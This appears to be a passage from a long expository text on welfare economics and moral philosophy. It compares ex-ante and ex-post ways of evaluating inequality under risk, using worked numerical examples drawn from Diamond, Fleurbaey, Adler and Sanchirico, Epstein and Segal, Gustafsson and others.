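If we use the exponential form with κ = 0.25 instead, each 3 in the table becomes 3.26 and the other values stay the same. The choice between the Atkinson and exponential forms doesn't affect the rankings in this example, but the order of averaging does.

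The strength of the aversion can still matter. At ε = 0.5, the EDE of (9, 1) is 4, so the coin flip and safe equality tie under both ex-post rules. With a lower ε, or with κ below about 0.13, even an ex-post evaluator prefers the coin flip.

At the other extreme, as ε or κ grows without limit, each 3 falls towards 1. The ex-ante evaluator then judges by the lowest expected utility, while an evaluator using expected EDE averages the lowest utility in each state. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) applies the same two orders to choosing where to put a facility, comparing the largest expected cost to anyone with the expected value of the largest cost. In research on voting and fair division, "ex post" often means, more strictly, that a fairness condition must hold in every possible result and not just on average.

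### Why the values differ

The gaps in the table come from Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, the average of the function's values is never higher than the function's value at the average input. For example, the logarithms of 9 and 1 average 1.10, but the logarithm of their average, 5, is 1.61.

The inverse of an increasing concave function is convex, so the inequality is reversed for g⁻¹. Expected EDE is therefore never lower than the equivalent level under the additive rule. In the shared-risk example, undoing the logarithm in each state and then averaging gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5, whereas averaging the logarithms and then undoing the logarithm gives 3.

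The Atkinson and exponential EDEs are themselves concave functions of the whole list of utilities. Jensen's inequality therefore also implies that the EDE of people's expected utilities is at least as high as the expected EDE. Since an EDE never exceeds the mean, for every prospect

additive equivalent ≤ expected EDE ≤ ex-ante value ≤ utilitarian value.

Each step along this chain removes the penalty for another kind of variation. Under the additive rule, any variation in utility between people or between states lowers a prospect's value. Only inequality between people within a state lowers expected EDE, and only inequality in their expected utilities lowers the ex-ante value. None of these lowers the utilitarian value.

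The additive rule counts as ex post because its evaluator, unlike the ex-ante one, applies g before averaging over states. The order of summing doesn't matter, since averaging each person's g(u) over the states and then adding across people gives the same total as adding across people within each state and then averaging. In effect, the evaluator is a utilitarian who uses g(u) in place of u. Such an evaluator treats a risk to one person in the same way as inequality between two, and so dislikes shared risk even though such risk creates no inequality. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, objects that this is more risk aversion than people's own interests warrant.

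Expected EDE is the only one of the three rules that depends on how people's outcomes are correlated. We can turn shared risk into the coin flip by swapping B's utilities between heads and tails. Each person's chances stay the same, but expected EDE drops from 5 to 3. In *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) use the convexity of g⁻¹ to prove that such a swap always lowers expected EDE, even if society includes other people whose utility is fixed. The additive and ex-ante rules give the same value before and after the swap.

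In an intermediate case, each group tosses its own coin, so the four equally likely outcomes are (9, 9), (9, 1), (1, 9) and (1, 1). At ε = 1 their EDEs are 9, 3, 3 and 1, which average to 4, the same as safe equality. With the exponential form at κ = 0.25 the average is 4.13, so the functional form changes the ranking here. The ex-ante value is 5 and the additive equivalent is 3 at ε = 1, as for the coin flip and shared risk.

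Fleurbaey gives a version with deaths. Consider three hazards that threaten two people. One is certain to kill exactly one of them, another threatens each independently with a probability of one half, and the third kills both or neither with equal probability. The expected number of deaths is one in each case. An inequality-averse evaluator using expected EDE values preventing the hazard that is certain to kill someone most, and the one that kills both or neither least. Ex-ante and additive evaluators value preventing each of them equally, because each person's own risk is the same in all three cases.

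### When the orders agree

If there is no risk, all three rules give the EDE of the only possible outcome, as they do for the fixed gap and safe equality.

The two approaches also agree if g is linear, because then every step is an average, and the order of averaging doesn't change the result. Conversely, Adler and Sanchirico prove that if the ex-ante and ex-post values of a social welfare function agree for every prospect, the function must be a weighted sum of utilities, apart from a constant. Anonymity makes the weights equal. A utilitarian with one set of probabilities therefore never has to choose between the two approaches, but anyone who accepts the Pigou-Dalton principle sometimes does.

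For an inequality-averse evaluator, the rules agree only in special cases. Fleurbaey identifies two for expected EDE. If everyone is equal in every state, as under shared risk, expected EDE matches the ex-ante value because both equal everyone's shared expected utility. If the evaluator knows the final distribution and is uncertain only about who will be in which position, as under the coin flip, expected EDE matches the additive equivalent. The EDE is then the same in every state, so it doesn't matter whether the evaluator inverts g before or after averaging across states.

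The order also makes no difference with the Atkinson form if risk multiplies everyone's utility by the same factor, or with the exponential form if risk adds the same amount to everyone's utility. Suppose that utilities are (18, 2) on heads and (9, 1) on tails, so that heads doubles everyone's utility. With the Atkinson form at ε = 1, the EDEs are 6 and 3, which average to 4.5. The expected utilities are 13.5 and 1.5, and their EDE is also 4.5. With the exponential form at κ = 0.25, the expected EDE is 3.98, but the EDE of the expected utilities is 4.08. If heads instead adds 10 to everyone's utility, giving (19, 11), both exponential values are 8.26, but the two Atkinson values differ.

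With the Atkinson and exponential forms, the two approaches can conflict even when luck doesn't decide who ends up better off. This doesn't happen with the generalized Gini rules, which weight people by rank. If nobody's rank changes between states, each person's weight stays fixed and the rule acts like a weighted sum. In an example from Adler and Sanchirico, Jim and June have utilities of (4, 0) in one state and (9, 4) in another that is equally likely, so Jim is always better off. The alternative is a certain 3.7 each. They use the sum of square roots, which is the Atkinson form with ε = 0.5. Measured by the certain, equal utility level that would be just as good, the risky policy is worth 3.93 ex ante, 3.63 by expected EDE and 3.06 by the additive rule, so only the ex-ante evaluator would choose it over 3.7 each.

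### When everyone expects more but every outcome is worse

The ex-ante Pareto principle and statewise dominance conflict over the choice between the coin flip and safe equality. The Pareto principle favours the coin flip because each group expects 5 from it, compared with 4 under safe equality. Statewise dominance favours safe equality because, at ε = 1, both of the coin's outcomes are worse than each group getting 4.

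No other way of averaging can satisfy both principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this by comparing a coin toss that gives one person 80 and the other 20 with a certain outcome that gives both slightly less than 50. Under any strictly concave g, some equal level just below 50 is better than 80 and 20, so even a very mild aversion to inequality leads to the conflict. At ε = 0.1, the EDE of (9, 1) is 4.81, so the same problem arises if the safe, equal option gives each person 4.9 instead of 4.

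An ex-post evaluator who prefers equal, certain gains to a gamble does not violate the Pareto principle for final outcomes. Adler and Sanchirico make this point with an example in which Janet and John must choose between 400 extra units of utility each and a coin toss that gives one of them 900 and the other nothing. Both would choose the toss because its expected gain is 450. But however the coin lands, one of them ends up with more than 400 and the other with less, so neither option turns out better for both.

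The two approaches can also differ on whether a policy reduces inequality, even when it leaves the total unchanged. In another of Adler and Sanchirico's examples, two people start with utilities of (40, 60) on heads and (80, 20) on tails, and a policy changes these to (20, 80) and (90, 10). The gap widens from 20 to 60 on heads and from 60 to 80 on tails, yet their expected utilities move closer together, from (60, 40) to (55, 45). Any inequality-averse social welfare function therefore ranks the policy as an improvement when applied ex ante and as a worsening when applied ex post.

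Fleurbaey imagines a change in climate with the same structure. In one scenario the far north and south gain while the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. The final distribution of well-being is much worse in both scenarios than without the change, but nobody's expected utility falls. An ex-ante evaluator would consider the change harmless while knowing that they would judge it a disaster by the same social welfare function once it had happened.

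## What supports judging people's prospects, and where does it fail?

An inequality-averse evaluator who judges prospects wants people's chances to be equal, even if their final outcomes can't be. This fits the common practice of drawing lots for things that people can't share. The evaluator also never overrules a choice that raises everyone's expected utility. But they sometimes prefer a policy that turns out worse in every state, and may want to abandon a plan once the lots are drawn.

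### Tossing a coin for a prize

In 1967, Diamond argued against Harsanyi that when Ann and Bob have equal claims to a prize they can't share, tossing a coin for it is better than giving it to Ann. Utilitarian and ex-post evaluators are indifferent, because the winner has utility 9 and the loser 1 either way. An ex-ante evaluator agrees with Diamond, who preferred the toss because it gives Bob a "fair shake". Mongin and Pivato report Sen's caveat that the example is compelling only if we can compare Ann's level of utility with Bob's.

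Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe a court case with the same structure. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, which puts people with equal rights "upon an equal footing" and guards against partiality. Epstein and Segal add that a lottery spares society from "playing God" in matters of life and death.

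Only the point about equal footing supports the ex-ante rule. Lotteries also prevent favouritism, but a social welfare function that satisfies anonymity already does that. If an official whom everyone knows to be impartial gives Ann the prize without a lottery, and Bob still has a complaint, then chances matter in themselves. Eyal denies that they do in *Against Fair Chances*, arguing that fairness doesn't apply directly to prospects and that equalising them has no intrinsic worth.

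Even someone who sides with Bob may think the ex-ante rule goes too far, because it values the toss at 5, the same as giving both people 5 for certain. They may believe that a fair chance makes up for only some of the inequality in the result.

### A quadratic function

Epstein and Segal turn Diamond's view into axioms. They keep Harsanyi's other premises but replace society's independence axiom with two new ones:

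- Randomization preference: if two options are equally good for society, but someone prefers the first and someone else prefers the second, an even chance of each is better than either.
- Mixture symmetry: if two options are equally good, swapping their probabilities in a lottery between them makes no difference. Giving Ann a one-third chance of the prize and Bob two thirds is as good as the reverse.

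They prove that these axioms hold exactly when a quadratic function of expected utilities represents the social ranking. For two people, it is

W = a₁₁U₁² + a₂₂U₂² + 2a₁₂U₁U₂ + b₁U₁ + b₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are expected utilities and the a's and b's are constants. With more people, there is a product term for every pair. W must rise when anyone's expected utility rises. It must also be strictly quasi-concave, which means that the midpoint between two different but equally good lists of expected utilities is better than either.

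Their main example treats everyone alike and requires positive utilities. In terms of the mean m and variance V of expected utilities, its EDE is

√(m² − K × V),

where a larger K means more aversion to inequality. For two people with K = 1, the EDE of (9, 1) is √(25 − 16) = 3. This is the geometric mean, so the ex-ante Atkinson rule with ε = 1 is a special case.

Other ex-ante Atkinson rules fail mixture symmetry, even though they also favour the coin toss. At ε = 2, (9, 1) is as good as (1.8, 1.8). A lottery that gives the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4 has expected utilities of (3.6, 1.6) and an EDE of 2.22. Swapping the probabilities gives (7.2, 1.2) and an EDE of 2.06. Epstein and Segal accept that any strictly quasi-concave function can express a concern for fair chances, and their case for a quadratic one rests mainly on mixture symmetry.

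That axiom relies on a narrower idea of symmetry than a reader might assume. Suppose we extended it to three equally good options, so that swapping the probabilities of any two made no difference. The first option gives the prize to Ann, and the other two give it to Bob. Probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 are then a fair toss between Ann and Bob. Swapping the first two probabilities gives 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so Bob gets the prize for certain. The toss would therefore be no better than giving the prize to Bob. Epstein and Segal reply, reasonably, that the third option destroys the symmetry between the first two.

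The function in their example also works poorly for large populations. A gain to one person raises the mean, but it also raises the variance if that person is already well off. At K = 1, helping anyone whose expected utility is more than twice the mean lowers W. To rule this out for all positive utilities, K can't exceed 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of people. Under that limit, if half of 1,000 people expect 9 and half expect 1, the EDE is at least 4.998, which is almost the utilitarian 5. An evaluator can use a larger K without this problem only if nobody's expected utility is too far above the mean.

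### Respecting what everyone would choose

The other argument for the ex-ante order is that it respects people's own choices. Ann and Bob would both choose the coin flip over a certain 4 each, and it seems paternalistic to overrule them. In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) write that egalitarians must choose between irrationality and paternalism, "two great evils in mainstream welfare economics".

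However, people can agree on a policy for incompatible reasons. Suppose Ann thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and Bob thinks it has a 60% chance of landing tails. If they bet, the winner gains 10 units of utility and the loser loses 12. Each expects to gain 1.2, but their total utility falls by 2 whichever way the coin lands, so if they used the same probabilities, at least one of them would expect to lose. Mongin and Pivato call this problem "spurious unanimity". An evaluator can avoid it by calculating everyone's expected utility with a single set of probabilities, but then no longer simply defers to what people would choose.

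*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* shows that even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, a person's expected utility depends on how we pick that person out. Ann and Bob each expect 5 from the coin flip, but whoever loses the toss is certain to get 1. If a policy must be better on every way of picking people out, the Pareto principle no longer favours the flip over giving each person 4. It still favours a shared risk in which both get 9 or both get 1, because there is no certain loser. The paper presents this reading as promising. It rejects the alternative, on which one way of picking people out is enough, because that turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism.

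### Worse in every state

Fleurbaey's climate example is harder for the ex-ante evaluator to explain away. In it, either the extreme latitudes or the low latitudes gain at the other's expense. Suppose everyone has utility 5 without the change. With it, the two regions end up at (9.2, 1.2) or (1.2, 9.2), with equal probability. Each region's expected utility rises to 5.2, so an ex-ante evaluator welcomes the change. But at ε = 1, the EDE of either outcome is about 3.3, down from 5, so the same evaluator is certain to regret it.

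Fleurbaey defends statewise dominance by imagining an omniscient adviser who ranks final outcomes as the evaluator does but also knows which scenario will occur. Whichever scenario that is, the adviser would recommend preventing the change. The evaluator can work this out without asking, and has no reason to ignore the advice.

Such an evaluator also has a reason to avoid free information. If they learned which region would gain before they had to decide, they would reject the change, and everyone would have 5. If they don't find out, they can approve it and give everyone an expected utility of 5.2. This conflicts with a basic principle of decision theory that Fleurbaey cites, that learning more is never harmful if the same actions remain available.

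Diamond's preference for a coin toss is already enough to conflict with statewise dominance. Suppose that holding the toss causes a short delay, which lowers the winner's utility from 9 to 8.9. Someone who values fair chances will probably accept this small loss. Yet (8.9, 1) and (1, 8.9) are both worse than (9, 1), given anonymity and the Pareto principle, so the toss has a worse outcome in either state than giving Ann the prize. An ex-ante evaluator might try to reject statewise dominance only in cases like this, where somebody has to lose. The climate example differs because an equal outcome was available, but a rule based only on expected utilities can't take account of that difference.

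### The timing effect

Suppose Ann and Bob can have either 4 each or an unequal split, with a coin toss deciding whether the split is (9, 1) or (1, 9). No other lottery is possible. An ex-ante evaluator who chooses before the toss picks the unequal split, because both people expect 5 from it. If the same evaluator chooses after the toss, no risk remains, and at ε = 1 the evaluator picks 4 each.

*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) studies rules that pick one list of utilities from each set of feasible lists. One condition, linearity, requires that people's expected utilities be the same whether society chooses before or after it learns which set it faces. Any rule that satisfies linearity and Pareto optimality is utilitarian. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) adds that, for two people, a rule satisfies both conditions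 exactly when it is utilitarian and breaks ties in an egalitarian way.

Myerson's weaker condition, concavity, allows timing to matter but requires that choosing early never leave anyone with a lower expected utility than choosing late. Combined with Pareto optimality and the condition that removing unchosen options doesn't change the choice, it leaves only utilitarian rules and egalitarian rules (those that keep people's gains in fixed proportions). The exponential rule with a moderate κ meets the other two conditions but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must fail concavity. Under this rule, choosing early sometimes makes someone worse off, and that person would rather wait.

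### Why not toss again?

In Diamond's example, the timing effect seems to make the ex-ante evaluator toss the coin forever. Once Ann has won, giving her the prize has an EDE of 3 and tossing again has an EDE of 5, so the evaluator tosses again. The same reasoning applies to the next result.

Epstein and Segal reply that Bob has had his chance, so he and Ann no longer have equal claims. The evaluator still calculates expected utilities from before the first toss, including the result that didn't happen. If a second toss follows Ann's win but not Bob's, she has a one-quarter chance of the prize and he has a three-quarter chance. Their expected utilities are then 3 and 7, with a geometric mean of 4.58. Keeping to the first toss gives a geometric mean of 5, so the evaluator gives Ann the prize.

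Another example from Epstein and Segal shows a drawback of this approach. Two people need a treatment that adds 10 to a person's utility, but only one can have it. There are also two units of money to allocate. One unit adds 2 to a person's utility, and two units add 3. If social welfare is the product of expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the treatment and give each person one unit of money, so that each person's expected utility is 7.

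After the toss, the plan gives the winner 12 and the loser 2. An evaluator who ignores past chances and multiplies the two amounts would give all the money to the loser instead. That leaves the loser with 10 and the winner with 3, and 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. But if people foresee this change, each expects only 6.5 instead of 7, so both are worse off in advance. An evaluator who counts past chances adds to each person's amount what that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. The plan then scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196, and giving the loser all the money scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180, so this evaluator keeps the plan. However, this evaluator gives a small gain to the loser no more weight than the same gain to the winner, who is six times as well off. The evaluator who ignores past chances gives the loser's gain six times as much weight.

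The evaluator also needs a date from which to count chances, and Epstein and Segal's model doesn't supply one. This matters for their answer to Harsanyi's argument about the lottery of birth, in which they agree that society shouldn't reallocate people's genes at random because nature has already allocated them that way. But suppose the army must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. Drafting whoever has green eyes might be as fair as drawing lots if we count chances from before birth, but not if we start counting later. Diamond's example has the same ambiguity, so his conclusion depends on a starting date that the theory leaves open.

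### Plans that lower everyone's expectations

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, uses the timing effect to argue against the claim that the ex-ante order respects everyone's interests. He extends the ex-ante Pareto principle from single choices to plans. Under the extended principle, it is wrong to follow a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone a higher expected utility.

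The choice between 4 each and the unequal split has the structure of his example. An evaluator who decides after the toss chooses 4 each whichever way the coin lands, so both people expect 4 beforehand. If the evaluator always chose the unequal split, both would expect 5. Gustafsson shows that such cases exist for every strictly concave g. An ex-post evaluator would make the same choice after the toss, but is not committed to the ex-ante Pareto principle.

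Gustafsson rejects the objection that the evaluator knows they will abandon the better plan, so it isn't feasible. He answers that this is no excuse, because we are testing the rule that makes them abandon it. If they could bind themselves before the toss, for instance by passing a law, they would do so and avoid the problem, but his example contains no such option.

The evaluator could instead be resolute and judge every choice by people's expected utilities at some earlier time, much as Epstein and Segal do. Gustafsson tests two such times. If each decision-maker uses the time of their own first choice, the problem in the example returns when one person decides after heads and another after tails. Using the beginning of time avoids this, but many people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had an expected utility then.

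Resoluteness also undermines the reason for helping the worse off. After the coin lands heads, the resolute evaluator picks (9, 1) over (4, 4), although no uncertainty remains. In Gustafsson's version, the better-off person's gain can be only slightly larger than the worse-off person's loss, so the evaluator gives the worse off almost no priority. A defender can reply that priority applies to people's chances at the start, but Gustafsson finds it strange to give those chances weight once we know how the coin landed.

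### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

John Broome proposes a different way to accommodate Diamond's judgment. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains his view that fairness requires treating equal claims equally, whether or not anyone's claim is satisfied. If nobody gets the prize, the result is perfectly fair, though wasteful. If Ann gets it outright, Bob suffers an unfairness, which we can include in the description of his outcome.

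Suppose that being denied a chance lowers Bob's utility by 0.5. Giving Ann the prize then results in (9, 0.5), while the toss results in (9, 1) or (1, 9). Both outcomes of the toss are better, so statewise dominance now favours it. Even a utilitarian prefers the toss, because total utility is 10 rather than 9.5, and can accept all of Harsanyi's axioms. There is also no reason to toss again, because Bob has already had his chance. Diamond's example therefore no longer supports averaging over states first.

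Redescribing outcomes could make any preference satisfy statewise dominance, so the axiom would rule nothing out. For example, someone who welcomed the climate change could claim that equal chances add enough value to each outcome to make it better than 5 each. Fleurbaey and colleagues face this problem when they let the value of a final outcome depend on what might have happened instead. An evaluator in their framework could give every possible outcome of a policy the same value, based entirely on people's prospects, and so satisfy dominance while remaining purely ex ante. They add an axiom to exclude this.

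Fleurbaey suggests limiting redescription to facts about a person's own life. Bob's having had a chance of winning is such a fact, so it can count towards his utility, whereas the gap between him and Ann is a fact about the distribution. The axioms also regain some force if the evaluator has to say in advance how bad it is to be denied a chance. If being denied a chance lowers utility by 0.5, a utilitarian should refuse to toss when the delay would lower the winner's utility from 9 to 8.4. Fleurbaey and colleagues complain that Broome's approach, which Hammond shares, is too abstract for concrete applications. Without such a figure, an official can't use it to work out how much a fair lottery is worth.

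## What supports judging final outcomes, and where does it fail?

The basic reason for judging final outcomes is that well-being is what people end up with, and inequality is the gap between the levels they end up at. Someone with an even chance of a utility of 9 or 1 has an expected utility of 5 but will never be at 5. The difficulty is that an ex-post evaluator sometimes imposes a policy that lowers everyone's expected utility.

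### Judging each outcome on its own

Adler and Sanchirico base their case on the sure-thing principle, under which the details of a state shouldn't affect which of two policies is better if both do equally well in that state. Ex-ante evaluators break this rule. Suppose two policies both give Ann 9 and Bob 1 if a coin lands tails. On heads, the first gives (9, 1) again and the second gives (1, 9). An ex-ante evaluator prefers the second policy because it evens out their chances. But if both policies instead give (1, 9) on tails, the same evaluator prefers the first. The policies differ only on heads, yet the choice between them depends on what would happen on tails. An ex-post evaluator is indifferent in both cases.

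Diamond accepted the principle for individuals but rejected it for society. Adler and Sanchirico reply that ex-ante evaluators already rely on it when they calculate each person's expected utility, so they need to explain why society is different. They think fairness can't explain the difference, because equal expected utilities and fair treatment often don't coincide. Following an example of Broome's, they imagine an official who could give a prize to the shorter of two people, or research their family trees and give it to whoever has less Jewish ancestry. If nobody knows what the research would show, the second policy gives both people the same expected utility, but it is no fairer than the first. This is a good reply to anyone who judges policies by utilities alone, but it is weaker against someone who values fair procedures directly.

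Equalising chances can also waste utility. In another of Adler and Sanchirico's examples, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 100 units of utility, and the evaluator can give up 1 unit to toss again. Social welfare is total utility minus half the gap between the two people. Once someone has won, stopping is worth 50, but another toss is worth 99 because it makes their expected utilities equal again. An ex-ante evaluator who considers one toss at a time continues until only 2 units are left. An evaluator who foresees the later tosses stops at 64 units, still wasting 36. One who counts people's chances from before the first toss, as Epstein and Segal propose, stops after that toss.

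### How an ex-post evaluator comes to overrule everyone

Adler and Sanchirico prove that any continuous, anonymous social welfare function that satisfies Pigou-Dalton will, if applied ex post, sometimes reject a prospect that gives everyone a higher expected utility. Their result covers rank-weighted functions as well as the Atkinson and exponential forms. The argument has four steps:

1. Take an unequal distribution, such as (9, 4, 2), and let a lottery assign three people to the three positions, with all six arrangements equally likely. Everyone's expected utility is the mean, 5.
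2. Compare the lottery with a certain 5 for each person. We can turn any of the six arrangements into (5, 5, 5) by moving utility from better-off to worse-off people. By Pigou-Dalton, certain equality is therefore better than every possible result of the lottery, so an ex-post evaluator prefers it.
3. Now take a small amount d from each person, leaving everyone with 5 − d. By continuity, the evaluator still prefers certain equality if d is small enough.
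4. Everyone's expected utility is 5 under the lottery and 5 − d under certain equality, so the evaluator rejects the option that all three would choose.

The conflict grows with inequality aversion, because d can be any amount smaller than the gap between the mean and the EDE. For (9, 4, 2), that gap is 0.84 at ε = 1 and 1.52 at ε = 2.

Compensation can sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose two people have utility 300 each, and a policy will give one of them 500 and the other 200, with equal chances. Both expect 350, but at ε = 2 the EDE of either outcome is 286, so an ex-post evaluator rejects the policy. If the winner can transfer 150 to the loser without loss, both end up with 350 and the evaluator accepts the policy. But Adler and Sanchirico also consider a case where only a third of each transfer arrives. The best transfer then takes about 97 from the winner and raises the EDE to 295,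 still below 300.

Such losses are likely when the harm is death or severe illness, because money may do little for the victim. Private insurance may not help either, because people who maximise expected utility use it to move money to the states where it benefits them most, which may be those where they stay healthy. Adler and Sanchirico show that the two approaches are sure to agree on the best available policies only if the government can move utility without loss both between people and between states.

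They don't regard the conflict as a reason to give up judging outcomes. Each person's expected utility reflects only that person's interests, whereas the evaluator also cares about distribution, so some disagreement is unsurprising. The ex-ante Pareto principle also isn't a form of democracy, since people may vote for reasons other than their own well-being. Still, these points only explain why the evaluator disagrees with everyone. If all three people expect to do better from the lottery, it isn't obvious for whose sake the evaluator should refuse it.

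### What people would want if they knew

One reason for the evaluator to refuse the coin flip is concern for whoever will lose. Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve developed this argument in their 2013 paper *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* In the coin-flip example, Ann and Bob both prefer the flip to a certain 4 each, but only because neither knows how the coin will land. If they knew, the winner would still favour the flip and the loser would oppose it. The evaluator doesn't know who will lose, but does know that one of them will and that the loser would oppose the flip after learning the result. Ann and Bob's agreement therefore depends on ignorance of a fact that wouldn't change the evaluator's decision.

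Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this to breast cancer screening. In 2009, a US task force recommended against routine screening because its expected harms slightly outweighed its benefits. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, reduces the case to three people. Without routine screening, one will die and have utility 0 while the other two will have 1, so everyone's expected utility is 0.667. With screening, nobody dies, but tests and false alarms leave everyone with slightly less, say 0.65. Everyone therefore expects to do better without screening, but an ex-post evaluator with ε = 0.5 prefers screening because the EDE is 0.65 with it and 0.444 without it.

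Bovens is unsure about this verdict because the same numbers could describe alcohol policy. Under a lenient policy, most people enjoy cheap drink and a few become alcoholics. A strict policy prevents the alcoholism, but everyone loses some pleasure. He is less willing to overrule people here because he thinks alcoholics usually bear some responsibility for their condition. He says someone who attributes alcoholism entirely to genes and environment should treat the two cases alike. If he is right that responsibility matters, the evaluator needs to know more than the utilities.

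The appeal to full information also has a limit. Under shared risk, where a coin toss gives everyone 9 on heads or everyone 1 on tails, people who knew the result would still agree with each other. They would all want the gamble on heads and all reject it on tails. The evaluator can't tell which way the coin will land, and no one would lose while someone else gains, so the argument gives no reason to overrule people's preference for taking the risk.

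### Too much caution when everyone shares the same fate

An evaluator using the additive ex-post rule still overrules them and, at ε = 1, chooses a certain 4 for each person. Fleurbaey objects to this paternalism because a shared risk creates no inequality.

The source of the extra caution becomes clear if we calculate the additive equivalent in two stages. First take the EDE of each state, then combine the results as

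g⁻¹(E[g(EDE)]).

The evaluator applies g first across people, to express aversion to inequality, and then across states, to express aversion to risk. When everyone has the same utility in each state, the first stage changes nothing, but the second still lowers the value. People's utilities already reflect their own attitudes to risk, so the second stage adds a further penalty for risk.

The penalty can be extreme. Suppose everyone has utility 10 and could take a shared gamble with an even chance of a gain or a loss. With the Atkinson form at ε = 2, an additive evaluator rejects any gamble that could leave everyone below 5, no matter how large the possible gain. With the exponential form at κ = 0.25, it rejects any possible loss above 2.77. Fleurbaey and Zambrano derived these limits for how much one person can lose for another's benefit, but here they apply to a risk that everyone wants to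 take and in which nobody gains at anyone else's expense.

Adler and Sanchirico note that this problem arises even for Robinson Crusoe alone on his island. They offer two replies. Someone who thinks gains matter less the better off a person is may accept that morality requires more caution than people want for themselves. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can use a rank-weighted function, which reduces to ordinary expected utility when everyone is equal. Expected EDE also avoids the problem because it averages the EDEs directly. Fleurbaey proposes it partly for this reason.

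Fleurbaey suspects that some people favor extra caution when a whole population is at risk because a catastrophe would endanger later generations. If the evaluator already counts everyone affected, including those generations, the extra caution prevents no further harm. He also cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's point that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on particular people.

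The additive rule doesn't give catastrophes special priority. An evaluator who uses it values preventing each of Fleurbaey's three hazards equally, including the one that kills either both people or neither. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, thinks the ranking of such hazards depends partly on the kind of harm. On this view, catastrophe may matter more when people could die, and inequality may matter more when the worst result is that illness leaves them without money.

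### One person's risk and competing claims

Philosophers have argued over the same problem in cases simple enough to separate risk from inequality. Suppose Alice has an even chance of ending up with utility 8 or 1. A stranger must choose between two treatments without knowing which utility she will end up with. One adds 1.5 if she ends up at 8, and the other adds 1 if she ends up at 1. The first raises Alice's expected utility by more, 0.75 compared with 0.5. Suppose instead that Alice is certain to be at 8 and Bob at 1, and the stranger can add either 1.5 to Alice's utility or 1 to Bob's.

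In a 2009 paper, Voorhoeve and the philosopher Michael Otsuka argued that the stranger should give Alice the larger expected benefit when only she is affected, since her utilities already reflect what it would be rational for her to want. But when Alice and Bob have competing claims, they argued, the stranger should help Bob. They direct this argument against the priority view, Derek Parfit's name for prioritarianism. Wlodek Rabinowicz had proposed applying that view to risk through what amounts to the additive ex-post rule. At ε = 1, raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the sum of logarithms, while raising someone from 8 to 9.5 adds 0.17, so the rule favours the smaller benefit in both cases.

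Bovens sets out where each of them stands on these cases and on two more, in which Alice and Bob both face the gamble:

| | Otsuka and Voorhoeve | Parfit and Rabinowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone faces the risk | Larger benefit | Smaller benefit |
| Alice is certain to be better off than Bob | Smaller benefit | Smaller benefit |
| Both face the risk and share the same fate | Larger benefit | Smaller benefit |
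| Both face the risk and have opposite fates | Smaller benefit | Smaller benefit |

Parfit disagrees with Otsuka and Voorhoeve about whether a low level of well-being calls for extra weight in itself, or only when someone else is better off. In a 2012 reply, he accepted that the stranger should choose the smaller benefit for Alice even when nobody else is involved. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the extra weight comes from the claims of people who end up worse off than others through bad luck, and nobody has a competing claim when Alice faces a risk alone.

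Bovens takes a middle position, that it is reasonable, though not obligatory, to be more cautious on someone else's behalf than they would be themselves. A person who gambles and loses can take responsibility for the result, but good people find it harder to accept having gambled with someone else's life. This may excuse a cautious stranger, but it gives little support to the additive rule. It concerns the decision-maker's feelings rather than the value of Alice's outcomes, and it doesn't explain why caution should be exactly as strong as aversion to inequality, as the rule requires.

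Parfit's own view isn't purely additive either. As Bovens reads him, he would rate a shared risk and a coin toss equally, but would prefer either to giving the prize directly to one person, because he also cares about people's chances. The additive rule rates all three equally. Bovens admits that the textual evidence for Parfit rating the shared risk and the coin toss equally is not conclusive.

### When people disagree about the probabilities

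So far we have assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. When people's probabilities differ, the case for following their unanimous preferences is weaker, and even utilitarians must choose between the ex-ante and ex-post approaches.

Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, restate an example that Philippe Mongin published in 1997. A government is considering a bridge between an island and the mainland, and nobody knows which way most of the traffic will go. The islanders want it to go towards the mainland and think it probably will. The mainlanders want and expect the opposite. Suppose, for illustration, that each group gains 4 if the traffic goes the way it wants, loses 6 otherwise, and thinks the gain has a probability of 0.7. Each group then expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, so everyone supports the bridge. Their unanimity is spurious because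 it rests on conflicting beliefs, as it does when Ann and Bob agree to bet on a coin but disagree about its chances.

Utilitarians who add up people's own expected utilities get 2 and build the bridge. But whichever way the traffic flows, one group gains 4 and the other loses 6, so utilitarians who add up utilities in each state get −2 and reject it. If pᵢ(s) is the probability that person i gives to state s, and p(s) is the evaluator's own, the two totals are

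Ex ante: the sum over people and states of pᵢ(s) × uᵢ(s)

Ex post: the sum over people and states of p(s) × uᵢ(s)

Utilitarian evaluations before and after risk is resolved are sure to match for every prospect only if everyone shares the evaluator's probabilities. Mongin and Pivato prove a more general result that doesn't assume society adds up utilities. If society follows every unanimous preference between prospects, and its ranking of final outcomes doesn't depend on which state produced them, then everyone must have the same probabilities.

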